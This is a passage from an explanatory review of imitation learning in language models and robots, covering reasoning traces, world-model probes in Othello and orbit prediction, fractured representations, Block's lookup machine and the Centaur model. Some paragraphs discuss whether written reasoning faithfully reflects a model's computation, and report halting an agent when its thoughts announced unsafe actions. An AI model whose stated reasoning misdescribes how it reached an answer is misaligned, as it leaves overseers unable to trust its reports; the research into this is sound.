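where q is the probability that the student writes the explanation after seeing the expert's action, and p(z | x) the probability that it writes the same thing without seeing it. If the first explanation were ten times likelier with hindsight, its weight would fall from 1.39 to 0.14. Yang and colleagues drop this fraction because it is difficult to compute. They report that explanations quoting the expert's exact probabilities did not score higher than others, but an explanation can give the answer away in words. Their own example of a good explanation ends by recommending mostly folding, some calling and hardly any raising. The student still has to learn to write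 such a conclusion from the cards alone, so the leak does not make the training useless.

#### Results in poker, dice and cube stacking

The table shows *exploitability*, the amount a perfect opponent could win from a player, so zero means perfect play. The figures for the three-player game are a similar measure. Leduc is a simplified form of poker, and the situations are the distinct positions a player can face. In *expert iteration*, the student reasons without seeing the expert's action, and training keeps the attempts whose answers came closest to that action.

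| Game | Situations | Cloning without reasoning | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, small deck | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc, medium deck | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, large deck | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Three-player Leduc | 13,878 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

Plain cloning did best in the two smaller versions of Leduc, where the student could more or less memorise the expert's table. LeAct was far ahead in the largest version and in three-player Leduc. Yang and colleagues trained each method only once per game, so some of the differences could be luck, though the largest ones are unlikely to be.

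In these games, the students were tested on the same situations they had trained on. Flop Hold'em has about a billion situations, and training covered 80,000 of them. In that game, LeAct beat the cloned student by 0.060 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger compulsory bet) and the expert-iteration student by 0.062, with standard errors of 0.013 and 0.028. In another test, the students learned Leduc with half the card ranks and then played with the other half. LeAct's distance from the expert, measured by KL divergence, was 0.72, against about 2.1 for each of the other two students. Yang and colleagues call this a less catastrophic failure rather than clean transfer.

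The cube-stacking results are more mixed. The expert was a collection of successful runs by three large language models, which gives one action for each situation and no probabilities. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with a score for how closely the student's action matched the expert's. The right move on the right cube, within a centimetre of the target, earned 1, and the right type of move on the wrong cube earned 0.1. On 26 tasks that the language models had solved, LeAct placed 35% of the cubes correctly in a single attempt, compared with 54% for the student before this training. Its best attempt out of 64 placed 89%, compared with 82% before. On these tasks, the training made attempts more varied but worse on average, which helps only if someone can make many attempts and choose the best. On 20 tasks that none of the language models had solved, LeAct improved on the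 student's earlier result, from 48% to 58%.

#### Whether the selection matters

To test whether the scoring helps, Yang and colleagues trained two students from the same pool of explanations for the medium version of Leduc. The student given the best-scoring explanation for each situation ended up less exploitable than the student given a random one. In Liar's Dice, exploitability was 0.439 without scoring and 0.002 after two rounds with it, although the student without scoring may also have had less training. The expert's answers were just as important. When LeAct trained on its chosen explanations followed by the student's own probabilities instead of the expert's, exploitability in medium Leduc rose from 0.16 to 1.06.

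None of this shows that the explanations match the expert's reasoning, and they can't when the expert is a poker solver. Such a solver plays through the game repeatedly, and after each pass it shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. The result is a table of probabilities that contains no concept of a bluff or a strong hand. The student's explanation reaches the same action in a different way. Many lines of reasoning fit the same behaviour, just as many rewards do in inverse reinforcement learning, and LeAct selects the ones that help a language model predict that behaviour. It is a method for reaching the standard of competence and does not address the standard of process.

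Wu and colleagues also found that a student can learn from reasoning written after the choices were made. They trained one student on the reasoning that Gemini wrote while choosing each instruction, and another on reasoning that Gemini wrote later to explain the recorded instructions. The first student averaged 35% across the 14 kinds of task, and the second averaged 34%. However, Gemini was explaining its own choices, and Wu and colleagues suspect that another demonstrator's choices would be harder for it to explain.

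### Whether a robot needs its reasoning at run time

Training on written-out reasoning could help a robot in two ways. It might teach the network to notice useful features of a scene, in which case the robot could act without writing anything after training. Or writing out the reasoning might help the robot work out what to do. Wu and colleagues report that an earlier study by William Chen and colleagues supported the first explanation. Robots in that study benefited from training on reasoning but did about as well when they skipped it at run time. The reasoning used in the study consisted largely of object positions and similar visual details, which a network could learn to extract without writing them out.

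R³ tests freer reasoning. After imitating Gemini's traces, the student trains by reinforcement learning on demonstrations that contain only instructions. It writes its own reasoning and an instruction, and another model rewards it mainly for how well the instruction matches what the expert intended. Wu and colleagues then truncated or removed the finished student's reasoning without changing any weights. The last column of the table shows a different student, which first learned Gemini's traces, then trained by imitation on instructions alone, and writes no reasoning. The figures are average success rates.

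| Tasks | Full reasoning | Cut off after 100 tokens | Cut off after 50 tokens | Reasoning removed | Student that never reasons at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with demonstrated reasoning | 55% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 51% |
| Three with demonstrated instructions only | 38% | 35% | 20% | 16% | 39% |
| Five with no demonstrations | 40% | 39% | 35% | 36% | 34% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contributes causally to success. For R³ it clearly does, since removing it lowered the success rate by 18 and 23 percentage points in the first two rows. But the last column suggests that the tasks in those rows hardly require it. The student that went on to train without writing its reasoning did about as well as R³, except on the V-shape task, where it succeeded 43% of the time and R³ 69%. Much of the drop probably happened because R³ had learned to depend on its reasoning and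 had no practice in acting without it.

On the five unfamiliar tasks, removing the reasoning lowered performance by only four points, and R³ beat the student that never reasons by six. These differences are a fairer estimate of how much writing out reasoning at run time helps in new situations, though the six-point difference also includes the effect of reinforcement learning.

The team also ran a test on packing groceries with two simulated arms, using demonstrations from human operators. The demonstrations included instructions but no reasoning, so the model had to develop its own reasoning through reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 48% of attempts at new packing tasks, compared with 38% for a model that imitated the instructions without reasoning.

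### Trace length and human effort

People take longer over harder problems. A 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning write longer traces on problems that take people more time. Hu and colleagues tested whether student models that copy such a model inherit this pattern. In each of six tasks, they correlated the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of people's response time. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two logarithms.

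The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its students, and 0.53 for the comparison models, which had not learned from R1's traces. The students wrote about as much as R1 on average and got more answers right than the comparison models, but they distributed their effort less like people. They didn't distribute it much like R1 either. When Hu and colleagues compared which problems drew relatively long traces, the students' correlation with R1 was 0.32, slightly below the comparison models' 0.39.

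Hu and colleagues blame the way imitation assigns credit. Reinforcement learning keeps a long trace only if it led to a correct answer, whereas the imitation loss counts every token equally, whether it is filler or part of a crucial step. They also propose a "Linear Inflation Law", which says that the students write about 2.44 times as much as their counterparts, whatever the problem.

That law can't explain the drop in correlation. If a student wrote exactly 2.44 times as much on every problem, the logarithm of every length would rise by the same amount, and the correlation would not change. The figure of 2.44 comes from average tokens per correct answer, so it reveals little about individual problems. The students must have changed how they divide their tokens between problems, which the law does not describe.

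The study's evidence that reinforcement learning makes the difference is also limited. R1 is the only teacher, and it is much larger than its students. A better test would compare the students with same-sized models trained directly with reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues instead used instruction-tuned versions as controls, which may not be the exact networks DeepSeek started from. The team counted the whole response for those models but only the marked reasoning section for R1 and the students. Researchers also disagree about whether trace length measures computation, and de Varda and colleagues have had to defend their original finding in print.

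### Whether traces cause answers

A model's written reasoning can look sound and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers test for this by changing or deleting parts of the text. Suppose a model multiplies 37 by 24 and writes that 37 × 20 = 740, 37 × 4 = 148, and the sum is 888. An experimenter can change 148 to 158 and let the model continue from there. If it now answers 898, it was using that line, but if it still answers 888, it got the number some other way. Deleting the line instead tests whether the model can do without it.

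Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several results of this kind. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' reasoning traces had little causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely reduced performance. A team at New York University found that a model could sometimes use a row of dots in place of readable reasoning.

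The trace may still matter despite the deletion result. If 30% to 60% of steps have almost no effect, the remaining steps still do something, and some of the idle steps may only repeat what another step established. The dots result is more striking, but dots can't replace every kind of reasoning. Each dot gives the network another position where it can compute. Because every dot is identical, however, writing one does not feed an intermediate result back into the network as new input, as writing "148" does. Dots can therefore replace calculations that run side by side, but not a long chain in which each step needs the result of the one before.

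Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then gave the right solution. Kambhampati thinks that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls approximate retrieval. On this view, the trace adds text to the input that makes a good answer more likely, much as a person might mumble to jog her memory, and the meaning of that text largely doesn't matter.

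If that is right, a student that imitates traces may be learning useful cues instead of a way of thinking. LeAct fits this account well, because its score rewards any text that moves the student towards the expert's action, whether or not the argument is valid. But LeAct also shows that the choice of text can matter, since training on the best-scoring explanations worked better than training on random ones. The two results come from different models and tasks, and they are compatible if the content of a trace matters in some cases and not in others.

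Thought Cloning is a clear case of written thoughts controlling behaviour. When Hu and Clune gave the agent correct thoughts instead of its own, its success rate rose. They could also prevent nearly all the behaviour they had declared unsafe by halting the agent whenever it wrote that it planned to act that way. The agent's design made this control likely, because the part that chooses actions receives the current thought as an input at every step. A language model can also read its written reasoning, but it can work around a wrong line by using the original question.

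Kempt and Lavie argue on philosophical grounds that simulated reasoning is a form of reasoning, and that it covers part of what people do when they reason. They accept that reasoning models began by imitating how people think out loud, and that the models lack human understanding. But a model can try an approach in writing, find a mistake and use what it has written to reach a better approach. Unlike a parrot, it gains information from its own output. Kempt and Lavie also expect simulated reasoning to be brittle, because models with no experience of the world and little common sense can mistake one problem for another that looks similar but differs in substance.

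This argument works only where the model uses the steps it writes. In the multiplication example, if altering a line changes the answer, the model is using the written steps to calculate, and it seems odd to deny that this is reasoning just because the model learned it by imitation. If the answer stays the same whatever the lines contain, the written steps did not produce it, and the argument has to apply to some hidden process instead. The experiments suggest that both cases occur, even within a single trace.

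Even a trace that the model relies on can describe its internal computation poorly, just as the student's single line of algebra was correct but left out her search. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic told Quanta Magazine he doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to describe their reasoning faithfully.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the critical research. He says that a well-known failure that Apple researchers reported in 2025 came from a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He also says that OpenAI's model reasoned as a person would when it solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. As evidence, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models'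 raw traces, so outside researchers must run deletion and corruption tests on open models, and the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

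## Whether accurate prediction yields the rules behind the data

A model's written reasoning can inaccurately describe what the network computes, so researchers need other tests to find out what a predictor has learned. To test Sutton's claim that language models have no model of the world, they also need to define what would count as one.

A *world model* is an internal representation of the states and rules that produced the data, and it must be usable for tasks other than the one the network trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this with a set of possible states and a function φ that assigns one of them to each input x. If x is a written list of everything the tea-maker has done so far, φ(x) might be "kettle boiled, bag in the cup". Two lists with the steps in a different order can lead to the same state. A task fits the world model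 if its answer y depends only on the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g. One such task is determining whether the cup is full.

Researchers use three tests, which establish different things. In a *decoding* test, they train a small extra model, called a probe, to read the state from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce while processing an input. If the probe can tell whether the kettle has boiled, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it.

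In an *intervention*, the experimenter changes the activations that encode the state, for instance from "boiled" to "cold", and watches the output. If the network now predicts that the tea-maker will switch on the kettle, it was using the encoded state for the task it was trained on.

In an *adaptation* test, the experimenter trains the network a little further on a new task that depends on the same state, and checks how it generalises. This test comes closest to the definition of a world model, which has to be usable for other tasks.

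### Othello from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Researchers train networks on transcripts that list only the squares played. To predict a legal move, a network has to derive from that list the information a player would get by looking at the board.

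Kenneth Li and colleagues trained such a network in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), and their probes recovered the board from its activations. But a probe's success can depend on how the experimenter describes the board. Vafa and colleagues point out that Neel Nanda and colleagues got different results depending on whether they recorded the discs on the standard board or relative to the player whose turn it was.

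Li and colleagues also edited the network's activations to change the colour of a disc in its representation of the board. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board, so it was using this representation to predict moves.

A later analysis found that the network tracks the board with a large collection of local rules. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites one of them, which marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would use one rule about trapped lines for the whole board.

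### The inductive bias probe

A learner that has seen only a few examples has to generalise from them somehow, and its *inductive bias* is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. Vafa and colleagues use this tendency as an adaptation test. For a game like Othello it works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 inputs, each with the label of its state.
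3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 datasets in all.

Inputs in the same state should always get the same prediction, and inputs in different states should often get different ones. Write m_D(x) for the prediction on input x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = average of 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over datasets and pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

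D-IB = 1 − average of 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over datasets and pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

where 1[...] is 1 if the predictions match and 0 if they don't. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them.

Suppose move lists A and B both lead to board 1, while C and D both lead to board 2. There are four ways to label the two boards.

| Labels of boards 1 and 2 | Ideal learner's predictions for A, B, C, D | Flawed learner's predictions for A, B, C, D |
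|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

R-IB compares A with B and C with D in each row, for eight comparisons in all. The ideal learner's predictions match in all eight, for a score of 1, and the flawed learner's match in six, for 0.75. D-IB makes four comparisons per row, each between an input from one board and an input from the other. The ideal learner's predictions differ in 8 of the 16, for a score of 0.5, which is the best possible average because two boards get the same label half the time. The flawed learner's differ in four, for 0.25.

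Vafa and colleagues report both scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a learner that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

Researchers trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, and each network's top prediction was a legal move around 90% of the time or more. The networks did much worse on the probe. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB, while an untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the transformer rely more on the state of the board in new tasks. In the other four kinds of network, pretraining raised R-IB but lowered D-IB.

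A fall in D-IB means that the networks treat different boards as the same. Vafa and colleagues suspect that the networks group boards that allow the same next moves. Different boards with the same legal moves got matching predictions more often than boards with different legal moves. When the team fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. Knowing that set is enough to predict the next move, and a transformer can reread the whole transcript before predicting the move after that.

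D-IB is a harsh measure, though, because its labels are random and an ideal learner has to treat two boards that differ by one disc as unrelated. A network that stored every disc correctly might still give such similar boards the same answer, and boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike than other pairs. This objection doesn't apply to R-IB, since identical boards should get identical answers, and the 20 million games gave the transformer no advantage on that measure. Networks with better scores also did better on more natural tasks, such as telling which player has more discs.

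Pretraining helped more in a simpler world, where an agent on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. It raised the transformer's R-IB from 0.27 to 0.48 and that of an LSTM, an older kind of network that keeps a running summary of what it has read, from 0.46 to 0.78. Yet every network's top prediction was always legal, so even a perfect record of legal predictions did not guarantee that a network treated equivalent positions alike.

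### Accurate orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, which makes their positions predictable but doesn't explain them. Isaac Newton's law of gravity gives the force behind the motion,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that can predict orbits as Kepler did has also learned what Newton discovered. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in position.

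The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the recorded positions. It predicted the force poorly at the other positions. The examples contained enough information for the task, since a simple method with access to the true state predicted the forces well by basing each prediction on the two most similar examples.

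In a larger test, the team fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, so they included two known forces from each test system. They ran *symbolic regression*, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on the transformer's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five left out distance, although under Newton's law doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. When a learner with access to the true state made the predictions, the search found Newton's law every time.

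Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. The formulas are better evidence that it lacks Newton's law than that it has five other laws. Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, so it would also return strange formulas that differ between samples if the transformer's predictions were inaccurate and followed no law.

### What it took to get forces

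In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to the way the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token starts with a random internal code, so bin 3,500 is at first no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

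Liu and colleagues examined the original transformer and found that it had learned only a rough map of the coordinates. The best linear probe recovered them with an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The force depends on the distance, so a network with a distorted map cannot compute the force accurately.

In smaller experiments with a point swinging back and forth, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

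1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Finer bins allow more precise predictions but make the map harder to learn.

Liu and colleagues then built three assumptions into the training:

- *Nearby positions are similar.* The network receives coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens.
- *Predictions have to withstand small errors.* With plain numbers, errors compounded until planets fell into the sun or flew away. The team added random noise to the past positions during training, much as Zhang and colleagues disturbed an expert's commands so that a robot would learn to recover.
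- *The next position depends only on the recent past.* The network sees only the last two positions.

The first two assumptions were enough for the network to predict orbits accurately, but not for it to learn Newton's account of them. What the network represented depended on how many past positions it was given. The table shows how well linear probes could decode the force and the shape of the ellipse.

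| Past positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A network that is given only a planet's last two positions has to compute the pull of gravity to predict the next one correctly. Suppose the planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where gravity at that distance produces an acceleration of 1, and the positions are 0.2 units of time apart. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). In a straight line it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by about 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, which puts it at (0.980, 0.199), its true position to three decimal places. If the network is given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

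The network that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Better prediction therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. The forces became precise only when the researchers limited the network to two positions, which removed the information it needed to fit Kepler's curves. They chose two because Newton's laws require exactly that many. The idea that nature works locally is general, but someone studying an unexplained phenomenon would not know in advance how many observations to give the network.

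The new setup was also simpler than the original, with one planet and a sun of fixed strength. Its evidence comes from decoding the force from the networks, whereas the original network failed an adaptation test. The new networks might therefore represent the force precisely and still be unable to use it for a new task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for, and that a network from which they can decode the force does not output Newton's equations.

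### The same picture from two different networks

The two orbit networks made somewhat different predictions, but Kumar and colleagues compared networks whose outputs were practically identical. They used small networks that each draw a single image by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. The image shows the network's output for every possible input, and the activity of each internal unit can also be displayed as an image.

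The originals came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images, chose the ones they liked and bred new images from them. One line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout as the one that produced the skull, gave it random weights and trained it to reproduce the image pixel by pixel. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce a loss. This is imitation with the first network as demonstrator, and the copy's image matched the original almost perfectly. They compare the original network to a human brain and the copy to a language model trained to mimic it, though they call the analogy imperfect.

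In the original network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and particular units correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The copy's units show a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the final layer. Changing some single weights in the original opened the skull's mouth, and changing others made it wink, while changing single weights in the copy produced meaningless distortions.

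They call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be separate affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce the fractured kind, perhaps in large language models too. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues for a similar conclusion from theory, without experiments.

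Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning is part of the cause. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later features built on the symmetry. The copy was trained on the finished picture from the start. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method to reuse.

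### How far the skull bears on language models

The skull example shows that an imitator can match its demonstrator's output on every input and still work differently inside. This is a problem for the argument that predicting people perfectly would require thinking like them. The example doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

The copy was trained on a single picture, and nothing in that task rewarded it for representing symmetry only once. A language model has to fit trillions of tokens with a limited number of weights, and its training data includes addition in countless contexts, so a shared method would need far fewer weights than separate ones. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a network's representations and that the design of modern models may already help. They suggest testing the effect of more data by training one network on many skulls. But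 they worry that data will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge, where a model most needs general principles.

Much of Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is behavioural. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They say it may have developed one general procedure for counting, or may simply have had better coverage of the cases. GPT-4's correct answers fit both explanations, so they do not refute the hypothesis, and testing it properly requires looking inside the models.

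### Tests on small networks in 2026

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can reach an orderly solution on its own. They trained image networks, removed units whose activity nearly duplicated that of other units, and retrained the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units showed clearer and more symmetrical patterns. Three standard ways of removing weights did not have this effect, even when they left the same number of weights. Orderly solutions appeared only at certain network depths, which differed from image to image.

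Do and colleagues scored a network by the share of its weights that they could change slightly while a vision-language model still recognised the picture. A weight with little effect on the picture would also count towards the score, so the score partly measures robustness. The results are still evidence against the claim that gradient descent must produce a patchwork, although the orderly solutions were only partial and needed the right wiring and depth.

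Human taste may not be essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the visitors. A skull network from that experiment was less fractured than the copy made by gradient descent, but lacked separate controls for features such as the eyes and mouth.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to steer gradient descent. One network learns a task while keeping its internal activity easy to compress, and a second network learns to compress that activity. One test was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1.

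A transformer trained in the usual way on this task learned its training problems in under 1,000 steps, but got almost every new problem wrong for tens of thousands of steps more. After about 79,000 steps, it solved at least 99% of new problems. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. With the second network, the median run needed about one-twelfth as many steps.

In the ordinary run, the transformer was trained only to predict the answer, with a standard penalty on large weights, and it eventually went from memorising examples to solving problems it had never seen. So prediction can yield a general rule, at least in a small, closed domain. But generalising took about 80 times as long as fitting the training data, and someone who stopped training once the model got those examples right would have missed it.

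In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley, two members of Kumar's team, tested whether a network's organisation affects what happens when it learns something new. They began with the V-shaped function |x|. They built a network by hand that computes it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so that a single later weight can change the slope on both sides, and compared it with networks that had learned the same function by gradient descent.

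They then trained the networks on only the right half of the V, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it back, 20 times. Afterwards, the hand-built network had preserved the left half much better than the others, provided that the slope changed in small steps. When the new target was a sawtooth instead of a different slope, the hand-built network forgot more than the others.

The Picbreeder networks gave similar results. When the team repeatedly trained the skull networks on a small region to open and close the mouth, the original kept the rest of the face intact, while the copy's face deteriorated. Painting an X on one side of the skull damaged both. A unified organisation therefore helps with changes that suit it but can hinder others.

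Lehman and Stanley also note that the same data can be organised neatly in more than one way. Between −1 and 1, a V is identical to part of a repeating triangle wave. A network organised around the wave would be just as orderly as one organised around the V, but would make different predictions outside that range. The recorded data don't determine which rule is right, and the same problem arises when inferring a person's goals from her behaviour.

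### Evidence from inside language models

Language models contain some orderly structure. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, describes 2023 work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, which found that models encode places and dates along directions in their activations. A linear probe can read the location of a city or the date of an event, much as it can read a planet's coordinates. Being able to decode this information does not show how the models use it.

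Even when a concept can be decoded from a network's activations, altering those activations to change it may affect other concepts too. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that split activations into separate features. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts.

Anthropic's researchers have found that a model reuses some of its parts for different tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two pathways. One estimates that the answer is around 92, and the other works out the last digit from 6 + 9. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues cite this addition as an example of fractured heuristics because the first pathway only estimates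 the answer. But the last-digit pathway was also active in quite different settings, such as working out the year in a journal citation, so the model had not built a separate one for each.

The same team gave the model a question that requires two facts, asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and output "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it output "Sacramento". The step from state to capital therefore worked with a state that was not in the question, as expected if the model stores the two facts separately and combines them.

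These experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, on a limited set of prompts. They show that training based largely on prediction can produce reusable parts, which would be unexpected under the strongest version of the fractured hypothesis, but not that these parts resemble human ones. Claude added numbers by combining an estimate with an exact last digit. This works, but it is not the method taught in school, which Claude described when asked how it had done the sum.

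## Matching human behaviour without matching human cognition

Claude got the sum right, but not by the method it described, so a correct answer is weak evidence about the steps behind it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that converses as well as a person but never works anything out.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time and tries to tell them apart. Block imagines programmers writing out in advance every sensible conversation that could fit into that time. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the current one and outputs the next line. The machine would pass the test just by searching a list, and any wit in its replies would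 have come from the programmers.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. The machine only has to be possible in principle, because he is arguing against the view that intelligence consists in behaving a certain way.

The standard reply to the objection that a machine could pass the Turing test by looking up stored replies is that no such machine could exist. If the judge types 100 words and each could sensibly be any of ten, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (Stuart Shieber, 2015) defends behavioural tests on this ground. A system that passes a long test must produce its replies from something far more compact than a table, which means exploiting regularities in language and the world. Good conversation is therefore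 evidence against lookup, but it is weaker evidence that the system works as people do, since many compact processes could give the same replies.

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent but disagrees with Block about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine's use of language shows its lack of intelligence, not its inner process. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The comparison fits stored replies well, but it fits a language model less well when the question is new, because nobody has given the model the answer.

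### Centaur, a language model trained on human choices

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task, such as gambling or sorting objects into categories. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., *Nature*, 2025) presented Centaur, a single model for any experiment that can be described in words.

Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The team rewrote each experiment by hand as text. Each document contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and chose in a session.

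They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They froze those weights and added a small trainable correction to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, Y its output, W the frozen weights and α a scaling factor. Training adjusts only L₁, which has eight columns, and L₂, which has eight rows. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has about 67 million entries, while L₁ and L₂ have about 131,000 between them. The added weights came to 0.15% of Llama's size. Training minimised log-loss on the participants' choices and ignored the rest of the text, so this is behaviour cloning with 60,000 demonstrators.

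The team trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44, the same as if it had given every choice participants made a probability of 64%. The table converts all the losses this way.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Existing cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
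| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice among three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None |

Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them. Some of its advantage may come from adapting to individuals, since it had access to each participant's earlier choices, while each cognitive model used one set of parameters for everyone. But Llama had access to those choices too, and it did no better than the cognitive models with new participants.

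The other rows test generalisation. Psych-101 had tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model's parameters came from a two-option task, and its 38% is hardly better than guessing. The training data also excluded logical reasoning, where Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but still poorly.

Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through experiments on its own, feeding its own choices back as input. This is a harder test because errors can accumulate. In a task that involved choosing between two sources of reward, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8.

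Another task, the two-step task, separates two ways of learning. The participant picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other's, and the planets hold varying amounts of treasure. Suppose she picks the first ship, it flies to the second ship's usual planet, and she finds treasure there. If she simply repeats rewarded choices, she will pick the first ship again, but if she considers the routes, she will pick the second. Across simulated runs, Centaur showed both patterns and mixtures of them, as people do, rather than always behaving like an average participant.

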